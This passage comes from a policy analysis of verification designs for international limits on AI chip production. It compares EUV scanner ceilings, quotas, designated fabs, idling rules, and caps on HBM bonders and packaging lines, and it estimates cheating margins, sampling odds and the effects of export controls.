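Some of the difference would come from test wafers and from layers the fab reprinted after a mistake. But 2 million passes could also print 100,000 undeclared AI wafers, so inspectors would ask for the test wafers and the repair records.

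This audit would miss mislabeled wafers. On the same process, a wafer of AI chips takes about as many scanner passes as a wafer of phone chips, so a company that reported AI chips as phone chips would have no unexplained passes. The audit would not have caught the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo and that ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

The audit would also not limit spare capacity. If the quota held but the number of scanners doubled, the agreement would look successful each year while the potential for a sudden increase in AI chip production kept growing.

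### AI chips only in designated fabs

Governments could permit only a few fabs to make AI chips and keep inspectors there permanently. Operators of all other advanced fabs would promise not to make AI chips, and inspectors would visit those fabs only to check that promise. Inspectors would use a scanner registry to see which buildings had the equipment to make AI chips.

The START I arms control treaty offers a partial precedent. Scher and colleagues note that it banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites so that inspectors wouldn't have to tell missiles and space rockets apart there. For a similar reason, they want members to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computer hardware. They estimated in 2025 that only two or three fabs supported the TSMC process behind most AI chips, which suggests that a short list of fabs might be feasible.

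Phone-chip makers would probably prefer this arrangement because their fabs could show inspectors finished wafers and keep detailed production records private. Fabs with AI customers would accept much closer monitoring. Companies could also design new AI fabs to be cheaper to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency already publishes guidelines for doing this with nuclear facilities.

Requiring separate fabs for AI chips would make manufacturers less flexible. TSMC moves work between processes as demand changes, and its 3 nm customers include both Nvidia and phone companies. If TSMC had to make their chips in different fabs, an AI fab might be partly idle while a phone fab had too many orders. Moving a product to another fab also takes time, because engineers have to prove that the new line gives good yields. Concentrating the world's AI chip production in a few buildings would also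 make that production easier to stop. Some governments would consider this an advantage, but the host country might not.

Showing that a fab makes no AI chips is also harder than counting the ones it makes. Harack and colleagues discuss this general problem and recommend building agreements around declarations, because inspectors then need to find only one discrepancy to prove a violation. For example, a single wafer of accelerators would prove a violation at a fab that had declared none.

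### Idling scanners where inspectors can't work

The draft treaty would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors cannot track. An idling rule would go further and stop the plant's scanners. Compliance would be easier to verify, since inspectors can see whether a scanner is running, and ASML would know this from its own data. If the plant stopped only its AI chip production, inspectors would have to examine whatever it was still making.

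Scher and colleagues point to a similar rule in ordinary regulation: American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments act before a dispute can arise and, at a minimum, allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification system. A fab that later refused inspectors would then be less likely to have scanners.

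Stopping every scanner is a powerful threat, perhaps too powerful. TSMC earned roughly $32 billion from its leading-edge processes in the third quarter of 2026, or about $350 million a day. If a broken camera or a dispute over one visitor's access stopped every scanner, phone makers and hospitals would lose chips along with AI companies. Governments would be reluctant to impose such a penalty, and chipmakers would know it. A graduated rule would be more believable. A fab might lose the use of a tenth of its scanners after a week without access and more each week after that, with a neutral panel to handle genuine faults.

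The rule would also have the least effect in China, where it might matter most, because according to ASML China has no EUV scanners to idle. The agreement could cover immersion DUV scanners, most of which also come from ASML, but withholding service from them would take about a year to have a serious effect.

### A ceiling with capacity reserved for other products

A government could also cap scanner use and reserve part of the allowance for non-AI chips, which would set an AI quota measured in EUV passes. If the world's allowance were 186 million passes and governments reserved half of them, AI chips could use at most the other 93 million, enough for about 46 gigawatts of AI chips.

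Officials would have to set the size of the reserve by forecasting demand for phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers, just as the drug quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite depend on a forecast of medical need. Buyers would face shortages if the forecast were too low, while a forecast that was too high would leave scanners idle or require governments to release the unused passes to AI companies during the year.

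An auction would need less forecasting. Governments could sell two kinds of permit, one for any chip and one only for non-AI chips, and adjust how many of each they sold as prices changed. A single auction with no permits reserved for non-AI chips wouldn't help, because AI companies would buy most of the permits.

But separate prices would reward false labels. Suppose a permit for any chip costs $500 per pass and a reserved one costs $50. A company that made an AI wafer with 20 reserved passes would save

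20 × (500 − 50) = $9,000

That is nearly half of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes TSMC charges for a 3 nm wafer. The reward would grow as AI computing became more valuable.

### Telling AI chips from other chips

The main objection to combining a scanner ceiling with a chip quota is that any exemption for other products brings back the inspections the ceiling was supposed to avoid. A ceiling alone can be enforced without knowing what each wafer is for, but if phone chips get their own share, someone has to check that the chips made under it are phone chips. All five designs require this kind of check, so all of them are more intrusive than counting machines.

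The exemption creates more work for some products than for others. An accelerator is easy to recognise by its HBM after packaging, but a wafer in a fab has no HBM on it yet. Die size is a useful clue at that stage. About 60 large AI dies of roughly 800 square millimetres fit on a wafer, compared with several hundred phone processors of about 100 square millimetres. A camera above the line could tell these two patterns apart, but it would be less useful for server processors and gaming chips. A designer could also split an accelerator into smaller dies to make the wafer look more ordinary. Inspectors would need to see the design files in those cases.

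They wouldn't have to examine every wafer. If 1% of a fab's supposedly ordinary wafers held AI chips, an inspector who picked 300 at random would have only a 5% chance of missing all of them:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The necessary sample stays about the same however many wafers a plant makes. With 300 from each of 20 plants, inspectors would check 6,000 wafers a year out of several million. In the example with a 30-gigawatt quota, 1% of the other products' 126 million passes would be enough to make about 0.6 gigawatts of AI chips. This fairly modest effort would therefore keep falsely labeled AI chips to an amount that is small relative to the quota.

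The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the wafers themselves, that the fab can't hide any before the inspectors arrive, and that the inspectors can recognise an AI chip. The Sophgo order suggests that even a chipmaker may fail to recognise one.

Some chips are hard to classify. If 5% of the non-AI passes went to gaming and server chips that could also run AI models, those chips would amount to more than 3 gigawatts. A larger sample wouldn't settle whether they should count toward the quota. Negotiators would have to decide, and probably decide again when companies designed new chips to fall outside the definition.

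Inspectors do need access to the fabs, but this would involve less work than the objection implies. Random samples would be enough for most ordinary products, and inspectors could limit chip-by-chip tracking to accelerators.

### How much the scanner count limits cheating

Supporters of a combined design can reply that inspectors will make mistakes, and that a limited number of scanners limits what those mistakes could cost. The count alone sets only a very loose limit. With 314 scanners and a 30-gigawatt quota, a chipmaking industry that lied about everything could still make 63 gigawatts of undeclared AI chips. Meters on the scanners would reduce this a great deal. For illustration, suppose inspectors can measure the total number of passes to within 2%:

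error: 0.02 × 186 million ≈ 3.7 million

AI chips hidden by the error: 3.7 / 2.0 ≈ 1.9 gigawatts

Every chipmaker in the world would have to under-report by the full 2% to reach that figure. A single company with 100 scanners could hide about 0.6 gigawatts.

Cheating would also become easier to notice over time if the meter errors were random. A 2% error in each month's total would shrink to about 0.6% in the yearly average (2 / √12 ≈ 0.6), because high and low readings would partly cancel out. A company that hid 2% of its passes every month would then stand out. Averaging wouldn't help with a meter that always read 2% low, so inspectors would sometimes have to check the meter against a hand count of wafers.

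The ceiling keeps the error from growing in absolute terms. With 724 scanners, the same 2% error would hide more than 4 gigawatts, and inspectors would have to become more than twice as accurate to keep the possible cheating at its original size.

Undeclared passes aren't the only risk, and the possible errors add up. The next table uses the same illustrative quota.

| Way to cheat | Assumed limit of the inspections | AI chips hidden in a year |
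|---|---|---|
| Undeclared passes on declared scanners | Meters accurate to 2% | 1.9 GW |
| AI wafers labelled as other products | Samples rule out more than 1% | 0.6 GW |
| Undeclared scanners | Inspectors miss two machines | 0.6 GW |
| All three | | 3.1 GW |

The total is about a tenth of the quota. Baker points out that, in general, the margin of error for each part of a verification system has to be smaller than the margin the whole agreement can accept. If governments could tolerate 3 gigawatts of hidden chips in total, they couldn't allow 3 gigawatts for each kind of cheating.

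A tenth might be acceptable for an agreement meant to slow the whole industry, but not for one meant to stop every secret project.

### What HBM and packaging records add

By Patel's figures, 1.9 gigawatts of Rubin chips would take about 100,000 3 nm wafers and more than 300,000 DRAM wafers, so a cheater would have to hide the memory as well as the processors.

A count of HBM is also a sharper test than a count of scanner passes. A 2% error in the passes applies to everything the scanners print, including phone chips. An error in the HBM count applies only to products that use HBM, which are nearly all AI chips. If inspectors could match deliveries to within 0.5%, the most that could go missing under a 30-gigawatt quota would be

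0.005 × 30 = 0.15 gigawatts

That is less than a tenth of what the scanner meters could miss. Packaging records would provide a further check on the same chips.

Scanner records remain useful for chips that don't go through advanced packaging plants. An accelerator with on-chip memory and conventional packaging would not appear in those plants' records or in the HBM count, but its wafers would still need EUV passes. Combining the checks can therefore catch cheating that a more accurate check would miss on its own.

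### Why several checks may fail together

Harack and colleagues explain why two imperfect checks can be much better than one. If a cheater has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another, the chance of getting past both is

0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

This holds only if the two checks fail independently, as they point out. Factory checks often won't. Suppose that scanner meters, HBM counts and packaging counts would each miss a particular violation 10% of the time. If their failures had nothing to do with one another, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. Now add a 5% chance of something that defeats all of them at once:

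0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

The violation is now about fifty times as likely to go undetected. Making one of the counts more accurate would hardly reduce that risk, because nearly all of it comes from the shared failure.

This could happen in several ways. Companies under one owner or government could coordinate false records, and a false description at the start of production would go undetected in every later count. If every plant used meters from the same supplier, one software flaw could affect them all. The accelerator with on-chip memory and conventional packaging is a milder case, since a single design choice removes it from two of the three checks.

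Inspections can also fail because the inspected company controls what visitors see. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The case shows how people can forge an on-site inspection, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). That paper's plan relies on inspectors comparing serial numbers with official records and taking photographs marked with the time and place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a determined person can fake basic serial numbers. An insider who could put false numbers on chips might also be able to alter the inventory that inspectors compare them with.

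Governments could make the checks more independent by buying meters from different suppliers, sending separate teams to the fab and the packaging plant, and comparing records from companies in different countries. A team that had never seen the factory's paperwork could also look for chips already in use. Baker suggests combining production checks with a search for undeclared data centres, which would rely on evidence such as satellite images and purchases of data-centre equipment.

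Intelligence agencies would provide another source of evidence outside chipmakers' control. Baker looked at the four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations in three of those countries, and routine IAEA inspections didn't prompt them in any of the four.

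### How the designs compare

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the arguments above, and they assume that China joins and admits inspectors to its fabs.

| Design | Enforceability | Precision | Coverage | Disclosure required | Speed of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner ceiling with an AI quota | Good, and the ceiling limits a sudden increase if the agreement fails | High until other products need more than the ceiling leaves them | Nearly all AI chips | Scanner locations, AI chip output, samples of other wafers | Months for the quota, years for the ceiling |
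| AI quota with a scanner audit | Good against undeclared wafers, but spare capacity can grow | High | Nearly all AI chips | AI chip output, passes on each scanner, samples of other wafers | Months |
| Designated fabs | Good if inspectors can recognise AI wafers elsewhere | High, though some capacity may stand idle | Nearly all AI chips | Full records at a few fabs, samples at the rest | A year or more |
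| AI quota with an idling rule | Strong if governments are willing to stop the scanners | High in normal use, low during a shutdown | Nearly all AI chips, but the threat is weak in China | AI chip output, samples of other wafers, scanner status | Months |
| Scanner ceiling with reserved capacity | Weak if false labels are profitable | High if the forecast is accurate | About 98%, since it misses chips made only with DUV | Passes used for each product | Months once the scanners have meters |

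The two limits differ in coverage because a quota on AI chips can apply to any fab that inspectors may enter, whatever machines it uses. If China stayed out of the agreement, every version of it would lose some coverage, and inspectors would learn nothing about Chinese production from auditing EUV scanners.

Combined designs do worst in the disclosure column. A quota with an audit requires companies to reveal everything a quota alone does, plus the activity of each scanner. Chipmakers might accept this more readily if inspectors needed only monthly totals, but inspectors would ask about yields and repairs if they found a difference they couldn't explain. Designated fabs would reduce the number of companies affected more than any other design here.

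The speed estimates depend heavily on politics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates monitoring and restrictions on equipment as possible now, but full control of chip production only as near-term. *Mechanisms to Verify* bases its estimate of less than a year for some checks on political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It calls its assumptions very optimistic and expresses low confidence in most of the estimates. With ordinary political support, steps that the table lists as taking months could easily take years.

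Governments could adopt a design in stages. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a registry of chip production could begin voluntarily, before any treaty required it. Companies could add scanner records then too, and inspectors could learn how large the unexplained differences normally are before a quota gave anyone a reason to cheat. Harack and colleagues also recommend gradual steps, such as temporary exemptions for a limited number of sensitive sites.

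Delay would weaken the scanner ceiling more than any other part of the combined policy. If governments began with an audit and added a freeze only at the start of 2029, ASML's plans imply that the freeze would cap the total at about 504 scanners instead of 314, or 60% more.

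## Capping the equipment used mainly for AI chips

Governments could avoid much of the work of telling AI chips from phone chips by capping machines used mainly for AI chips. The obvious candidates are the tools that stack HBM and the packaging lines that join it to a processor, since AI chips accounted for over 90% of their work in 2025.

### How memory makers stack HBM

An etcher, a machine that removes material with electrically charged gas, first cuts thousands of deep, narrow holes in each DRAM die. Other machines line the holes and fill them with metal. The filled holes, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry data up and down the stack. HBM4 has 2,048 of these data connections, twice as many as the previous generation, and up to 16 layers of memory, according to Evertiq (2025).

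The memory maker then grinds each wafer from the back until the metal shows, and cuts it into dies. A thermocompression bonder (TC bonder) stacks the dies one at a time, joining each to the one below with heat and pressure, according to Digital Today. Yields fall above 16 layers, according to TrendForce, so toolmakers are also developing hybrid bonders, which make the stack thinner by joining the metal contacts directly, without solder.

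The finished stacks go to a packaging line. Its machines make the interposer, place the processor and HBM on it with another kind of bonder, and attach the assembly to a base that connects it to the circuit board. The interposer's wiring is coarse enough that none of these steps needs EUV. A line has so many different machines that a cap would probably apply to its capacity, measured in wafers a month.

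### Who makes the tools

Hanmi Semiconductor, a South Korean company, leads the market for HBM bonders, but it is less dominant than ASML. It had 71.2% of the market in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year*. SEMES, a Samsung subsidiary, had another 13.1%, and a third Korean company, Hanwha Semitech, is fighting Hanmi in court over bonder patents (Wang, 2026, *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*).

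The machines are also cheap. A hybrid bonder costs over 10 billion won (about $7 million), more than twice as much as one of Hanmi's TC bonders, according to TrendForce, so a TC bonder probably costs $2–3 million. Hanmi's revenue of $247.7 million over those nine months implies a world market of

247.7 / 0.712 ≈ $348 million

That would pay for 115–175 bonders. It would not buy one of ASML's most expensive scanners, which cost nearly $400 million according to IAPS.

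HBM output gives a rough idea of how many bonders are in use. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply demand of about 34,600 million gigabits in 2026. Suppose each die holds 24 gigabits, and a bonder takes 15 seconds per die and runs 80% of the time. (The speed and running time are only illustrations.)

dies needed: 34,600 / 24 ≈ 1,440 million

dies per bonder in a year: (3,600 / 15) × 24 × 365 × 0.8 ≈ 1.7 million

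bonders needed: 1,440 / 1.7 ≈ 850

Inspectors could track 850 machines, most of them in the plants of three memory makers. Controlling the supply of new ones would be much harder. In 2024 Hanmi could build 264 TC bonders a year and expected to reach 420 by adding a parts plant for about 20 billion won ($14 million), according to Asia Business Daily's *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge*. New suppliers can also enter the market. In September 2026 the Korean newspaper ETNews reported that Hanmi's bonders for joining processors and memory had qualified for a Taiwanese chipmaker's production line, the first Korean machines of their kind to do so.

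Etchers are a worse target because American, Japanese and Chinese companies all make them, and fabs use them for nearly every kind of chip. By 2015, the US government had given up on controlling one broad class of etcher. After an industry association told it that a Chinese company sold comparable machines, officials visited the maker and a fab that used one, and concluded that the export control was ineffective (Federal Register, 2015). That decision did not concern HBM, but industry sources told CSIS that Chinese firms are making more progress in etching and deposition, the main steps in making TSVs, than in lithography.

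Chinese bonders are less mature. *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that three large Chinese toolmakers, Naura, AMEC and Huahai Qingke, are moving into hybrid bonding, cutting and grinding equipment, though much of it is still in early testing. Some are entering the field through acquisitions, according to *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026). None of them needs to repeat ASML's 17 years of work on EUV to build this equipment.

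| | EUV scanner | HBM bonder | Etcher for TSVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | ASML | Hanmi, SEMES, Hanwha and others | Several, in at least three countries |
| Price | $200 million or more | Probably $2–3 million | Millions of dollars |
| Size | 180 tons, in 40 freight containers | Far smaller | Far smaller |
| Dependence on the maker | Very high | Probably much lower | Significant for foreign machines in China |
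| Chinese versions | A prototype | Some in testing | Similar etchers on sale since at least 2014 |
| Other uses | Phones, PCs, servers, cars | Few | Nearly all chips |

The entry on dependence is the least certain. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes an American bet that Chinese yields will collapse if foreign engineers stop servicing lithography, deposition and etching tools. A similar ban might also hurt owners of bonders, but they could turn to a rival maker, which owners of lithography scanners can't do.

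### How quickly packaging capacity grew

TSMC's recent expansion shows how fast a capable company can add packaging lines. Epoch AI estimated the figures up to 2025. The 2026 and 2028 figures come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), and the 2027 figure comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

| Year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
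| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 (expected) |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 (reported) |
| 2028 | 260,000 (planned) |

CoWoS capacity will have grown about ninefold in three years, much faster than forecasters expected. In 2024, industry sources predicted only 70,000–80,000 wafers a month for 2026, according to Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*.

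TSMC also used existing buildings. In August 2024 it bought a display factory from the Taiwanese company Innolux, and it planned to start packaging chips there on a small scale by the end of 2025, about 16 months later, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, Chen reported, so a company with a suitable building and experienced staff might have a line running in about a year.

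A secret project would probably be slower, because TSMC had willing suppliers and nothing to hide. But it could also be much smaller. If each wafer holds 15 large packages, a line that handled 1,000 wafers a month could produce

1,000 × 12 × 15 = 180,000 accelerators a year

This is less than 1% of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026. If each accelerator has eight stacks of 12 layers, the accelerators would need about 17 million memory dies. Ten bonders could stack that many in a year at the speed assumed above, and would cost $20–30 million in total, a small fraction of the price of one EUV scanner.

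The owner of a hidden packaging line would still need processors and memory dies. If inspectors tracked those closely, the line would have little to package. But most of the enforcement would then come from tracking the dies, and the cap on packaging tools would add little.

### Where the work could move

A cap that named only TSMC's CoWoS would be easy to avoid. TSMC has already outsourced some of this work to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 accelerators meant for China, according to Chiam and colleagues. DIGITIMES Research forecast that by the end of 2025 TSMC would have capacity for 65,000 wafers a month, and ASE and Amkor together would have 17,000 (SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS monthly capacity to reach 65,000 wafers next year* (2024)), or about a fifth of the three companies' total.

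Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the large interposer with small pieces of silicon that bridge neighbouring dies. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU already use it to different degrees. TSMC is developing a method called CoPoS, which uses panels instead of round wafers (Chen 2026, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*). Negotiators could cover all these methods by capping any production line that joins a processor to HBM, but they would need a common unit for wafers, panels and bridges.

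A cap on the number of bonders has a similar problem, because it doesn't limit how much memory each bonding step adds. HBM4 allows memory makers to use 32-gigabit dies instead of 24-gigabit ones, so each step can add a third more memory. AI companies could also turn to accelerators with less HBM or none, as they could under an HBM quota.

The cap's effect also depends on which part is scarcest. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought that the packaging shortage was easing and that leading-edge wafers now limited production. In July, TSMC's chief executive still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). If companies have more packaging capacity than wafers to fill it, a freeze would not reduce output until the wafer supply caught up.

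### What export controls have achieved so far

The United States began controlling some of this equipment in December 2024, when it added 24 types of chipmaking tools to its export rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The new controls cover advanced machines for making TSVs but still allow sales of TSV equipment for older kinds of chips, as CSIS explains.

The rules can also cover machines made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) presumes that every computer chip was made partly with American tools, so a foreign machine that contains even one chip can need a US licence. Japan and most EU countries have exemptions, but South Korea, home of the main bonder makers, does not.

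The controls still have gaps. They do not target equipment for hybrid bonding, according to AI Frontiers. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* reported in March 2026 that Hanmi first showed its new bonder, which joins processors and memory, at a trade fair in China. This suggests that Hanmi saw Chinese chipmakers as potential customers, though it doesn't prove that Hanmi sold one there.

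The Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly began buying HBM equipment in February 2024, ten months before the controls. According to an analysis cited in an AI Frontiers article, CXMT probably has enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027. The same article estimates, with great uncertainty, that Chinese companies can make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to the H100.

That is a small share of world output, but the tool controls may have done little to keep it small. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* attributes China's weakness in HBM and AI chip packaging more to past underinvestment than to export controls. If that is right, China's current investment could close part of the gap even if the controls worked as intended. The controls' full effect will be easier to judge once CXMT has used up its stockpile.

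A worldwide cap on bonders would need support from more governments than a cap on EUV scanners. The Netherlands and the United States can together cut off the supply of EUV scanners. For a bonder cap, South Korea would also have to join, as would China once its own toolmakers improved. Even close allies are struggling to agree on controls. On 30 November five more EU countries, including Germany and France, backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

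### More precision, but less control

The gain in precision is real. Suppose AI accounts for 90 of every 100 packages, and a cap removes 25. If all buyers take equal cuts, precision is 90%. If AI companies outbid everyone else, the other buyers lose their 10 packages first and AI loses the remaining 15:

15 / 25 = 60%

With AI at 60% of leading-edge wafers, a scanner cap has a precision of 60% in the first case and zero in the second. The advantage may shrink somewhat as other products adopt advanced packaging. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 because AI agents are increasing demand for processors (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*), and some of those processors will go into ordinary servers.

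However, an agreement that relied mainly on capping this equipment would probably lose more in enforceability than it gained in precision. No bonder maker has ASML's power to cut off supplies and repairs, and a buyer who lost access to Korean machines might soon be able to get Chinese ones.

Inspectors would therefore have to enter the memory and packaging plants to enforce the cap. They could then count HBM stacks and finished packages, which measure the output of AI chips more directly than the number of bonders does. A quota on those products would be at least as precise as the equipment cap, and companies could not get around it by running their machines faster.

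Equipment limits could still support such a quota by restricting spare capacity. If TSMC froze its packaging capacity at the end of 2026, it would have half of what it plans for 2028. A scanner freeze would leave the world with 38% fewer scanners than ASML's plans imply for the end of 2028. But a country that left the agreement could receive new packaging tools seven to nine months after ordering them, or immediately install any it had stored.
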